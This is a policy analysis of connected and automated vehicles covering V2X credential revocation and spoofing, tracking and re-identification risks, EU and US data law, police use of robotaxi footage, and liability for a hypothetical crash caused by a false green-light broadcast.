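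The designers expected every car to be able to store a revocation list of at least 10,000 vehicles, or one in 30,000 of the American fleet. If one car in a thousand had a faulty radio, the list would need 300,000 entries, and most cars might store only part of it. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that getting updated lists to cars in dense traffic remains difficult.

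A hacked car or one with a broken sensor can also send a false position with a valid signature, as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out in proposing software to detect such messages. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) sent false satellite signals to real V2X units, imitating steady travel at 90, 145 and 200 km/h. The units did not detect the attack, which degraded the service.

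Brecht and colleagues reported that hacking the credential system would not directly endanger lives, but they assumed that messages would only warn a human driver. An automated car that brakes in response to a message needs a new risk assessment. The system's digital signatures may also need replacing within the cars' lifetime, because a large enough quantum computer could break them.

### How eavesdroppers can still follow a car

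Changing a car's pseudonym certificate does little to prevent tracking while an eavesdropper is in range, because the eavesdropper can see one pseudonym disappear and another appear in the same place. The European scheme is meant to make some changes happen out of range. A car changes its pseudonym at the start of a trip, again after 800 to 1,500 metres, and a third time after at least 800 more metres and a few more minutes. Later changes are much further apart.

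Escher, Sontowski and colleagues, in *How well can your car be tracked*, tested this scheme in a simulation of a day's traffic in Luxembourg with 214,315 cars. Their eavesdropper had receivers at 200 junctions and tried to match cars that left one junction with cars that arrived at another under a new pseudonym. Using only position and time, it was right in 12% of the matches it made. The messages also contain the car's length and width, and using these raised the figure to 71%.

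The eavesdropper tracked 83% of the cars it observed throughout their observed journeys. This overstates the weakness of the scheme, because about two-fifths of those cars never changed pseudonym while out of range. Among cars that twice returned to range under a new pseudonym, it tracked 63%. The simulation also left out buses and traffic from outside the city, and including them might have made matching harder. But 63% is far too high for a system meant to stop strangers from following people home.

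A field test needed much less equipment. Petit, in *Self-Driving and Connected Cars*, describes following a security guard's vehicle around a Dutch university campus for 16 days with two listening stations. The stations picked up only 68,542 of its 2,734,691 messages, or 2.5%, but this was enough to place it in the right zone of the campus 73% of the time. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) reports that two stations succeeded 40% of the time and eight stations 90%, apparently by a stricter measure. Presumably few other vehicles on the campus had V2X radios, which made this one easier to track.

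Cars can make their pseudonyms harder to link by not transmitting while they change them, but then they can't warn each other of a collision. They can instead encrypt messages inside a "mix-zone", such as a junction, where many cars change pseudonyms at once. Khodaei and Papadimitratos (2020), in *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks*, found that an eavesdropper could still link about 62% of pseudonyms across a mix-zone in rush hour and 73% at quieter times, because the road layout and the cars' speeds limit where each car can come out. When half the cars also broadcast messages from nonexistent vehicles, the eavesdropper's success rate fell from about 68% to 18%. Real cars would need a reliable way to ignore these fake vehicles, or they might brake for them.

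The simplest improvement would be to remove exact dimensions from the messages. Cars now report their length and width to the nearest 10 centimetres, and 99 of the cars on Luxembourg's register had a combination that no other car shared. Reporting one of a few size classes instead would probably be enough for most collision warnings. Robotaxis already have some protection, since identical cars in a fleet can't be told apart by size, and knowing where a robotaxi went doesn't identify the passenger.

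Defenders of V2X can fairly say that cars are easy to track without it. Cameras can read number plates, and many tyre-pressure sensors broadcast a fixed identifier. In *Can't Hide Your Stride*, Lizarribar, Scalingi and colleagues (2026) recorded the sensors' signals along a road for ten weeks, using receivers that cost as little as $100. They studied 12 known cars closely and also picked up signals from at least 20,000 cars.

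V2X would still add a risk if the authority paid for radios at every junction, because it would be building the kind of network that Escher and colleagues assumed their eavesdropper had. The authority could require roadside units to count passing cars and delete their messages within seconds, except after a crash. Notices about dead traffic signals and road closures don't create this risk, because a car can receive them without broadcasting anything.

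### Why removing names is not enough

NHTSA removes personal information from its public crash files, as NASA does from pilots' reports. This protects people fairly well when each record describes a single event, but poorly when records show the same person's movements over weeks.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, studied three months of phone records for a million people. Each record gave only the hour and the nearest phone mast, which covered an area of about one square kilometre. Four known places and times were enough to single out a person's records in 98% of cases. Using a model, the researchers estimated the figure at 93% for a country of 60 million. Their mathematical lower bound was only 22%, so the true figure is uncertain, but a fifth point raised the bound to 87%.

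Making the data less precise does little to protect privacy. An earlier study by de Montjoye and others found that the share of people who can be singled out falls with roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so data 1,000 times coarser (for example, with time periods ten times as long and areas 100 times as large) would only halve it. Deleting the coordinates may not help either, since *CAN-Trace Attack* (2025) describes how to recover a car's route from messages on its internal network.

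Robotaxi trip records would be safer than phone records if they had no rider number linking one trip to the next, but a single trip can still reveal a lot. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* reports that New York's published taxi records did not name passengers, but anyone with a paparazzi photograph of a celebrity getting into a numbered cab could look up the journey. A robotaxi also has a visible number plate, so a neighbour who saw a woman get in at ten past three could use the trip records to find out where she got out.

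### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Example | What safety analysts lose |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Full records only for crashes and serious near misses | Ordinary trips to compare them with |
| Aggregate | Monthly miles by city and type of road | Causes that depend on the hour, such as low sun |
| Limit access | Summaries for the public, detail for approved researchers, raw logs for investigators | Outside checks on the official findings |
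| Delete after a set time | Raw logs for two years, crash counts indefinitely | The chance to re-examine old cases |

Collecting less data is usually the best of these measures, because nobody can steal or misuse a record that doesn't exist. Crash rates, for example, require only totals, which companies can calculate themselves and the authority can audit.

Limits on access to data can do more harm than they seem to. Before the Washington air collision, for example, the airline couldn't see the radar data that would have shown the danger. A deadline for deleting data does less harm for automated vehicles than for most things an authority might study, because software updates make old logs less relevant. Investigators should still be able to keep the records of an open case.

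Companies can also combine figures without revealing them. Suppose a company with 12 crashes picks a random number, such as 40, and sends 40 to one computer and −28 to another. Neither number alone reveals the company's count. If every company does the same, the two computers' totals add up to the industry's total number of crashes. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) covers such techniques and others that calculate with encrypted data. These techniques suit research on the whole industry, but a regulator deciding on one company's permit needs that company's own figures.

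### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to data about anyone who can be identified, including through a vehicle. The main guidance remains the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). Under these guidelines, much as with a phone, a company generally needs the user's consent to read data from a connected car, unless the data are strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Zanfir-Fortuna and Colbert's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design* identified this as one of the draft's key points. The guidelines also encourage companies to process data inside the car where possible.

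Consent can't be the legal basis for compulsory broadcasts, because a driver who can't refuse hasn't freely agreed. In a joint opinion in October 2017, Europe's data protection authorities treated V2X messages as personal data and favoured a specific legal obligation as the long-term basis for processing them. *Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems and the New General Data Protection Regulation* notes that the authorities also found serious flaws in the broadcast design. The Commission's blocked 2019 act would not have created that obligation, because it left the radios voluntary. An equipment mandate would give the broadcasts a clearer legal basis, but lawmakers would have to show that the tracking risk was proportionate to the safety benefit.

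The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data those products generate and share that data with others, such as an independent garage. A robotaxi passenger probably gains little from this, because the operator owns the car. Public bodies can demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need, but outside an emergency they can't use this power to obtain personal data. A road authority that wanted regular crash or trip records would need a separate law.

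### American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies use records that they retrieve by a person's name or another personal identifier, so it might not cover a database that staff search by crash or location.

The rules are clearer for event data recorders, which save a few seconds of speed, braking and other data around a crash. NHTSA doesn't require them in ordinary cars, but specifies what they must record if a manufacturer fits them. In December 2024 it increased the pre-crash recording time it requires from 5 seconds to 20, with a first deadline of September 2027. Under a 2015 law the data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access the data, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and research that doesn't identify anyone. The owner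 of a robotaxi is usually the company, so this law protects the company rather than the passenger.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that mislead consumers. It alleged that General Motors (GM) had used a misleading sign-up process to collect precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles, then sold the data without proper consent. Insurers could use such data to set prices. Under the FTC's final order of January 2026, GM may not give this data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years it must, with some exceptions, get customers' express consent before collecting or sharing data from their vehicles.

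The FTC's action against GM was its first over connected-vehicle data, and it binds only GM. The case is also relevant to a public database, because customers signed up for services such as Smart Driver and their data reached insurers, who could use it to raise those customers' premiums. Insurers would also be interested in a safety database, so Congress would have to expressly prohibit them from using it for that purpose.

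### Police and robotaxi footage

A Waymo car has up to 29 cameras, so a fleet of 4,000 could carry as many as 116,000. In Los Angeles, police obtained Waymo video of a hit-and-run and published it to ask for help finding the driver. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* also reports that police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had sought Waymo footage with search warrants by 2023.

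It is harder to establish how often this happens. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of them, but the total covers all its platforms and doesn't show how many concerned Waymo. *Driverless Vehicles Are Newest Mass Surveillance Tool*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that Zoox and Motional don't publish figures. It also quotes a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that use of vehicle data could spread from hit-and-runs to tracking protesters.

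Reports differ on whether police have used robotaxi footage to investigate protests. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* reported that they had, always after a warrant or subpoena. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) found no evidence that they did so in the 2025 immigration protests in Los Angeles, where demonstrators vandalised Waymos. Both could be right if they refer to different protests. Unlike a warrant, a subpoena often doesn't require a judge to find probable cause.

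In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone location records. It's less clear whether the same protection covers a short video of a public street. A year of footage from thousands of cars, searchable by face, would be much more like the phone records.

A warrant rule also doesn't stop a company from calling the police itself. In July 2026 Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and reported two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Police had received a report of a real firearm, so it is hard to argue that Waymo should have done nothing. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, compared cabin cameras to a taxi driver checking the rear-view mirror. That comparison is reasonable for passengers, although a taxi driver doesn't keep a recording. It doesn't justify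 storing footage of people on the pavement.

A national authority needs very little of the footage that automated vehicles record. It could require companies to keep video of reportable events and delete or blur the rest within days. It could also require them to publish how many police requests they receive and how they respond. Police would lose some useful evidence, especially when a crime is discovered late.

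### A central target

The credential system protects drivers by dividing information about them between organisations. If a single road authority took over all of these organisations for efficiency, drivers would lose that protection. According to Brecht and colleagues, only the general manager, the policy office and the misbehaviour authority have to be central. The national authority could run those three and leave certificates and linkage to separate bodies, which would need a court order to combine their records.

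An attacker who gained control of revocation could make other cars reject messages from thousands of genuine vehicles. In the 2018 design, the only way to undo a revocation was to enrol each device again. The design limited the damage by giving different groups of devices separate revocation lists, so that the issuer of one list could not revoke devices in another group. The authority should keep that separation even though a single list would be easier to manage.

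Large databases of personal records also attract thieves and foreign governments. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Keeping data with companies isn't necessarily safer. In December 2024 researchers reported that Volkswagen's software company had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including precise locations for more than half of them. Companies would still hold their copies if a national copy were created, so there would be one more place the data could leak from.

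### Foreign software and data

A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans the sale of new passenger vehicles with connectivity or automated-driving software linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. The ban extends to communications hardware from the 2030 model year. The government is concerned that a hostile state could collect data on Americans or interfere with vehicles remotely.

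The rule still allows some vehicles of Chinese origin. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Waymo announced public rides in the Ojai, a minivan built with Zeekr, which is part of China-based Geely. Waymo adds its own driving system in the United States. The rule draws the line in a sensible place, since the greatest danger comes from whoever can read a car's data or update its software. But it doesn't make American software secure, and GM's data sales involved no foreign government.

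Since October 2021, China has required companies to store "important" vehicle data in the country and pass a security assessment before sending them abroad. These data include video of a vehicle's surroundings that shows faces or number plates, and data on traffic around military sites. Tesla set up a data centre in Shanghai to comply. Foreign companies also need a licensed Chinese partner to make the detailed maps that many automated vehicles use.

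Each government has a plausible security reason, but the restrictions make it harder to share safety lessons. A company that finds a fault in Wuhan may be unable to send the video to engineers in California. It might still be able to send a reconstructed scene without faces, number plates or real coordinates, if the authorities agreed that such a scene wasn't important data.

### Whether to build a national database

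Privacy advocates can argue against a national database even if it is never hacked and its officials are honest. Trip records would be compulsory for drivers and passengers, and removing names would not make the records anonymous. A future legislature could open them to the police, immigration officers or tax inspectors. Encryption would not prevent this, because the law could order the keyholder to decrypt the data. In 2025, reporters found that local police had searched a national network of number-plate cameras on behalf of federal immigration officers. The companies already keep their own logs, so a second copy would create this risk while adding little to safety.

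That case is convincing against a database of everyone's trips. The best reply is that a safety authority needs only detailed records of crashes and serious near misses, along with total mileage. The automated-driving crash reports NHTSA expects each year equal about one for every 5,000 Waymo rides at the company's current rate, and almost none would show where the same person went from week to week.

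Even in a smaller database, a single record of a crash outside a clinic can reveal something private about the passenger, and near-miss reports would add more records. But without a public record, outsiders would have to rely on whatever safety figures the companies chose to release. Congress could write limits into the law that creates the database, including bans on trip histories and on any use of the data for policing or insurance. A later Congress could repeal those limits, but it would have to do so publicly, and the authority would have no old trip histories to hand over.

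## Liability when vehicles rely on shared signals, rules and data

Crash records matter more to an injured person than to the police or an insurer, because she may be unable to win compensation without them. Her claim is even harder to win if the vehicle was relying on a signal or rule from someone else.

Suppose a contractor replaces the signal controller at a city junction and loads an out-of-date map file. The roadside unit now links the northbound lane to the wrong light and broadcasts green when northbound traffic has red. The message has a valid credential, which proves where it came from but not that it is correct. Low sun prevents a northbound robotaxi's cameras from identifying the colour of the light, so its software relies on the message. The car enters the junction at 13 metres per second (30 mph) and hits a cyclist who is crossing on green. Her medical bills and lost earnings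 come to $1.2 million, and a jury values her pain and other non-financial harm at $800,000.

Six days earlier, another company had told the city that the broadcast did not match the lamp. The national authority had certified the junction before the contractor changed the file.

### Whom the cyclist can sue

| Defendant | Her best argument | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the driving system | The car should have slowed until its cameras could confirm the green | The message was genuine and came from a certified junction |
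| Fleet operator | It did not check for known faults on its routes | Nobody had told it about this one |
| City | It had six days' warning | Immunity, or too little time for a repair |
| Equipment supplier | The unit should have rejected an out-of-date map | The city's contractor loaded the wrong file |
| Regulator | It did not recheck the junction | Immunity for decisions about how to inspect |

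American states decide most of these claims under their own injury law, which gives an injured person two main routes. She can claim negligence by showing that someone failed to take reasonable care, or bring a product claim by showing that something was defective, even if its maker was careful. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises other claimants' lawyers to bring both claims. He considers product claims harder to prove, and points out that a company can be negligent even when its software works as designed, for example by supervising its remote staff badly or ignoring earlier incidents.

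Her product claim looks fairly strong in California, where a design is defective if it fails either of two tests. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and most people would expect a driverless car not to run a red light. The second is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop from 13 metres per second, but only about two metres from 5 metres per second. Slowing down whenever the cameras could not confirm a green light would have delayed the car by a few seconds and might have saved her from serious injury.

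She can also take the robotaxi company to court, which its own customers may be unable to do because Waymo's terms require account holders to take injury claims to private arbitration. Cowan explains that these terms don't bind a cyclist without an account. A cyclist with the app on her phone might first have to argue over whether the terms cover a crash in which she was not a passenger.

If several defendants are at fault, the amount she receives depends on the state. Suppose a jury assigns 45% of the blame to a robotaxi company that makes and operates its own system, 35% to the city and 20% to the supplier. In California, any one of them may have to pay the full $1.2 million for her financial losses, but each pays only its own share of the other $800,000. If the supplier were bankrupt, she would lose its $160,000 share. In Texas, a defendant generally pays only its own share of the whole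 award unless it is more than 50% responsible. The city's share would be $700,000, but Texas caps a city's liability at $250,000 per person, so she would lose $450,000 even if every defendant were solvent.

### When public bodies have to pay

The usual reason for protecting public bodies from liability is that courts should not decide how elected governments spend limited money. If a city had to pay damages for every junction it could have improved, it might have little money left for improvements. This argument is weaker when the city has installed equipment that gives false information.

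Texas lets people sue over a faulty traffic signal only if the responsible body failed to repair it within a reasonable time after learning of the fault. The cyclist would have to show that six days was too long and that a radio message counts as part of a "signal". Texas courts distinguish equipment from information when they decide whether a public body has lost its immunity. If they treated the incorrect message as information, the city might owe her nothing. California has no comparable cap and makes public bodies liable for dangerous property they knew about and had time to fix. However, she would normally have to submit her claim there within six months.

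The federal government accepts liability for many of its employees' mistakes but not for decisions that involve policy judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court used this exception to protect the FAA's decision to check aircraft designs only selectively. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), it held that the exception did not protect officials who broke a mandatory rule when they approved a vaccine. A national authority would therefore probably be immune for choosing to inspect one junction in ten, but not for certifying a junction without a test that its own rules required.

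The authority would face more liability if it broadcast the message itself than if it certified a city's equipment. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse lamp fail. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on it, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working. The government is also liable for careless air traffic control. In December 2025 it admitted in court that failures by the Army crew and a controller had breached its duty of care to the victims of the Washington air collision.

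British law draws a similar line between failing to help and making things worse. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords held that a council was not liable for failing to paint "SLOW" on the road before a dangerous crest. But a council can be liable if it creates a trap for careful drivers, and a false green signal is closer to that than to a missing warning.

### Who pays first in Britain, Germany and the EU

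In Britain, the cyclist would not have to find out who caused the error to be compensated. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't need to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer, the council or the supplier. An insurer with access to the vehicle's records and experience of similar crashes is much better placed to pursue them than the cyclist is.

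The insurer might argue that the roadside unit, not the vehicle, caused the accident. But an accident can have several causes, and accepting the argument would defeat the purpose of paying the victim first. The courts have not yet decided how far "caused by" extends.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an immunity for the "user in charge", someone in the vehicle who is able to take over. If the system runs a red light while it is driving, this person does not commit a crime. The immunity ends if the system signals the user to take over and allows enough time to do so. The immunity would not affect the cyclist's compensation, because the insurer would still pay. It does not apply to a driverless taxi, because nobody in it could take over.

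Germany makes the vehicle's keeper liable without proof of fault. For a robotaxi, the keeper is usually the operating company, which can escape liability only by showing force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster. A faulty signal would probably not qualify. The law caps liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per event involving an automated driving function, twice the usual amount. The keeper must also arrange for a technical supervisor who can switch the system off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. The supervisor is liable only for negligence, such as approving a move into the junction without checking the camera images, and the keeper's insurance must cover this liability.

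German lawyers call a signal that shows green to conflicting streams of traffic *feindliches Grün*, or "hostile green". In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice held a public authority in North Rhine-Westphalia liable for such a fault under the state's public-order law, without requiring proof of negligence. A keeper that had compensated the cyclist could use this precedent against the city, but a court would have to decide whether a radio message has the same official status as a traffic light.

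The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, so robotaxis already in service will stay under the old rules. It treats software as a product and can cover a digital service that a product needs to work. One example in the directive is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If a carmaker agreed to connect its vehicles to the city's signal data, the cyclist could argue that the data had become a component of the car. She could also argue that the car was defective because the maker should have foreseen the effect of connecting it to an unreliable roadside unit.

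Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes her by showing that someone else's mistake contributed to the injury, although it can try to recover money from that person afterwards. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

| | Who pays the cyclist first | What she has to prove | Main limit |
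|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The insurer | The automated vehicle caused the accident | Covers only vehicles with official authorisation |
| Germany | The keeper and its insurer | The vehicle's operation injured her | €10 million per event |
| EU directive | The manufacturer | A defect caused her injury, with some help from presumptions | Covers only newly marketed products |
| US states | Whichever defendant loses or settles | Usually negligence or a defect | Immunity and caps for public bodies |

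For an injury this serious, the British and German systems would almost certainly be faster. But generous insurance payments could hide a failure to prevent the next crash. If insurers paid claims and passed the cost on in premiums, nobody would have much reason to correct the city's map file. Insurers therefore need to pursue the city and the supplier often enough to change how both behave.

### Whether obeying the rules should be a defence

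Since 1966, American law has rejected compliance with federal vehicle standards as a general defence to liability under common law, the rules that judges have developed through cases. A jury can treat compliance as evidence that a design was reasonable but still decide that a careful company would have done more.

The January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act repeats this rule for automated vehicles. A company that developed a safety case and reported its crashes as required would still face claims at common law. Brooks (2026), who leads the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told Congress that the draft's savings clause was "extremely ambiguous" and that it threatened negligence and product claims.

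His concern has some basis in case law. The draft would stop states from using certain laws, including any "other provision having the force and effect of law", to prohibit the sale of a system that has a safety case. In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the same phrase in an airline law could cover common-law claims. Still, ordering a company to pay the cyclist would not prohibit it from selling the system, and the clause expressly preserves common-law liability. Her claim would probably survive, but a lawsuit seeking to take the whole fleet off the road might not.

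A savings clause also doesn't rule out implied preemption, in which federal law displaces a conflicting state-law claim that Congress did not expressly forbid. Two Supreme Court cases about car equipment show how far implied preemption extends.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff had been injured in a 1987 Honda without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices so that several kinds could enter the market gradually. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a claim that the car should have had an airbag would frustrate that plan. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a passenger had died wearing a lap-only belt in a seat where the standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt. The Court let the claim proceed because regulators had allowed the choice mainly because of cost and did not consider the choice itself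 an important aim.

NHTSA has no standard for how well an automated driving system drives, so the cyclist's claim has little to conflict with. If NHTSA later let companies choose between cameras alone and cameras combined with V2X, its reason would matter. If it wanted to compare both in service, a company could rely on *Geier*. If it only wanted to spare smaller firms the cost of a radio, *Williamson* would help the cyclist. The regulator should explain why it allows a choice, because courts may rely on that explanation years later.

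A broader compliance defence would make liability more predictable and stop juries in different states from setting different standards. It would also seem fairer to a company that did what the government required. But a standard is usually a minimum, and the company may discover a problem long before the regulator does. Suppose slowing for unconfirmed green signals costs a fleet $1 million a year and prevents one $4 million injury every two years. A company that pays for its crashes would save an average of $2 million a year by spending that $1 million, while a company with a complete compliance defence would save nothing.

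The EU directive makes a sensible compromise: a manufacturer has a defence if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, but not merely because the product passed the required tests. In the cyclist's case, the company would have a defence only if the law had forced the car to enter on a certified green even when its cameras could not see the lamp, and such a rule would be hard to justify. The defence makes more sense for conventions, such as which of two robotaxis should reverse, because a company can't safely choose a different one. The defence should end if the company learns that the convention is dangerous and doesn't tell the authority.

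A person injured because of a bad rule would still need compensation, but if the company has a defence and the regulator has immunity, that person bears the loss. An authority that wants companies to follow its conventions exactly should accept liability for the harm those conventions cause, at least up to a stated amount.

### What juries have awarded and companies have paid

The largest American verdict concerns driver assistance, which left a person responsible for driving. In April 2019 George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

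In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensation at about $129 million in a case against Tesla. It assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share was therefore about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The two main design complaints were that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and had not done enough to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

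Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and a U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. The final amount is also in dispute. Michigan Public (2025) explains that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensation. Tesla counts only its own $43 million share of the compensation, which would limit the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs count the whole $129 million, which would set the limit higher than the jury's award.

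The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which insurers and other business groups joined, asks the court to reverse the verdict. It argues that Tesla met every industry standard in 2019, and that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had argued for restrictions on where Autopilot could work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief replies that the braking system could have stopped the car for hazards that weren't there, causing other collisions. This is a good argument against the braking system but a much weaker one against restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, which would not have caused sudden braking.

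The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, arguing that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Electrek acknowledges that this argument has academic support, but considers Tesla a poor example because the judge had sanctioned it for withholding crash data. A Florida bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance manufacturers died in committee in March 2026.

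| Case | Type of system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides and Angulo v. Tesla, Florida, 2019 crash | Driver assistance | $243 million verdict in 2025; appeal pending in August 2026 |
| Two California trials over Autopilot, 2023 | Driver assistance | Tesla won both |
| Teenager killed in California, 2019 crash | Driver assistance | Confidential settlement, September 2025 |
| Johna Story, Arizona, 2023 crash | Driver assistance | Settlement reported in July 2026; terms undisclosed |
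| Genesis Mendoza Martinez, California, 2023 crash | Driver assistance | Confidential settlement before trial |
| Pedestrian dragged by a Cruise car, San Francisco, 2023 | Automated driving | Settlement of $8 million to $12 million |
| Jenifer Hanki v. Waymo and Alphabet, San Francisco | Automated driving | Lawsuit filed in 2025 |

Most of these cases never reached a jury. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025) describes a series of secret settlements. In the Arizona case, Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that a Tesla struck Story as she helped direct traffic around earlier crashes in blinding sun. Mendoza's car hit a parked fire engine, and Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* notes that jurors would have heard Elon Musk's claims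 about Autopilot. Settlements spare families years of appeals, but they give courts few precedents and other companies little to learn from.

The automated-driving cases offer even less guidance. Fortune (2024) reported a range for the amount of Cruise's settlement. The settlement did not establish how a court would divide fault between the robotaxi and the human driver who hit the pedestrian first. In *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages*, Hanki (2025), a cyclist, alleges that a passenger opened a Waymo's door into her path. She accuses Waymo and Alphabet of negligence and of supplying a defective product, among other claims.

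Benavides is only partly relevant to robotaxis. The plaintiffs' main theories concerned a distracted driver and a system used on unsuitable roads, while in a robotaxi the company chooses the roads and nobody has to watch the road. But the Miami jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver. If the car had been driving itself with no one responsible for supervising it, the company could have faced most or all of the $129 million in compensatory damages, before any punitive damages.

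### What investigators learn and what a court may hear

The cyclist's lawyers will want the car's camera images, a record of the message the car received, and any evidence that the company had seen false greens before. Such evidence mattered in Benavides, where Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered them. The judge found in October 2025 that Tesla's violations had been "willful" and "deliberate".

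To keep witnesses candid, federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The NTSB interprets this bar as covering its analysis and its finding of probable cause. Courts can admit the factual reports by its staff, which it publishes separately. Its investigators can testify about facts but cannot give expert opinions.

Britain is more permissive about using accident reports as evidence. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a civil court could consider an official air accident report, including its expert opinions, and decide how much weight to give it. This saves a bereaved family the cost of repeating the investigation, but investigators worry that witnesses will become more guarded.

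A single crash in the United States can lead to two investigations whose findings are treated differently in court. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's compulsory crash report prompted NHTSA to open a defect investigation five days later, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2026). Federal law bars courts from admitting the NTSB's eventual finding of probable cause in a damages claim over the crash. No similar law excludes NHTSA's findings or Waymo's crash report, so a judge would apply the ordinary rules of evidence to them.

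Voluntary aviation safety reports have limited protection in court. Federal law can stop the FAA from releasing safety information that airlines give it voluntarily, but it doesn't clearly stop a judge from ordering an airline to hand over its own copy. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida gave pilots' internal safety reports a limited privilege. After a Comair crash in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, another federal court refused to grant one. An airline can't be sure in advance which approach a judge will take.

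A US federal law already offers a better model. Since 1987 it has protected reports and data that states and cities compile to identify dangerous locations under federal highway safety programmes. Claimants can't demand this material before trial or use it in court. Without that protection, cities would have a reason not to list their worst junctions when requesting repair money, because the list could be used as evidence against them.

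The Supreme Court examined the limits of this protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife had died at a junction in Washington State for which the county had already requested federal safety money. The Court upheld the law and ruled that it protects information compiled for the safety programme. It does not protect a crash report that the sheriff wrote for another purpose, even if the highway department later adds a copy to its file. Guillen could still obtain the original from the sheriff.

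In the wrong-signal case, this law might protect a list of faulty junctions that the city compiled to apply for a federal grant. It would probably not protect the warning the city received six days before the crash, because another company sent that warning for its own reasons. The law gives robotaxi companies no general protection for the information they share with one another.

A company's strongest existing protection is commercial confidentiality, which usually keeps records from the public but not from a court. Hawkins reports in *Waymo wins bid to keep some of its robotaxi safety details secret* that a California court let Waymo stop the state's Department of Motor Vehicles from publishing some of its safety information. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to give such material to the claimant's lawyers on condition that they keep it secret. The January draft doesn't specify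 what a court could admit as evidence from its national repository.

The authority could extend the *Guillen* rule to shared scenes and near-miss reports. The copy a company submits to the shared pool, and any discussion of it with other companies, would be inadmissible, but the cyclist could still obtain the original logs. A company then couldn't hide its logs by submitting them, and it wouldn't create new evidence against itself by warning others. The cyclist should still be able to prove that the company received a specific warning about this junction before the crash, since that is part of her negligence case.

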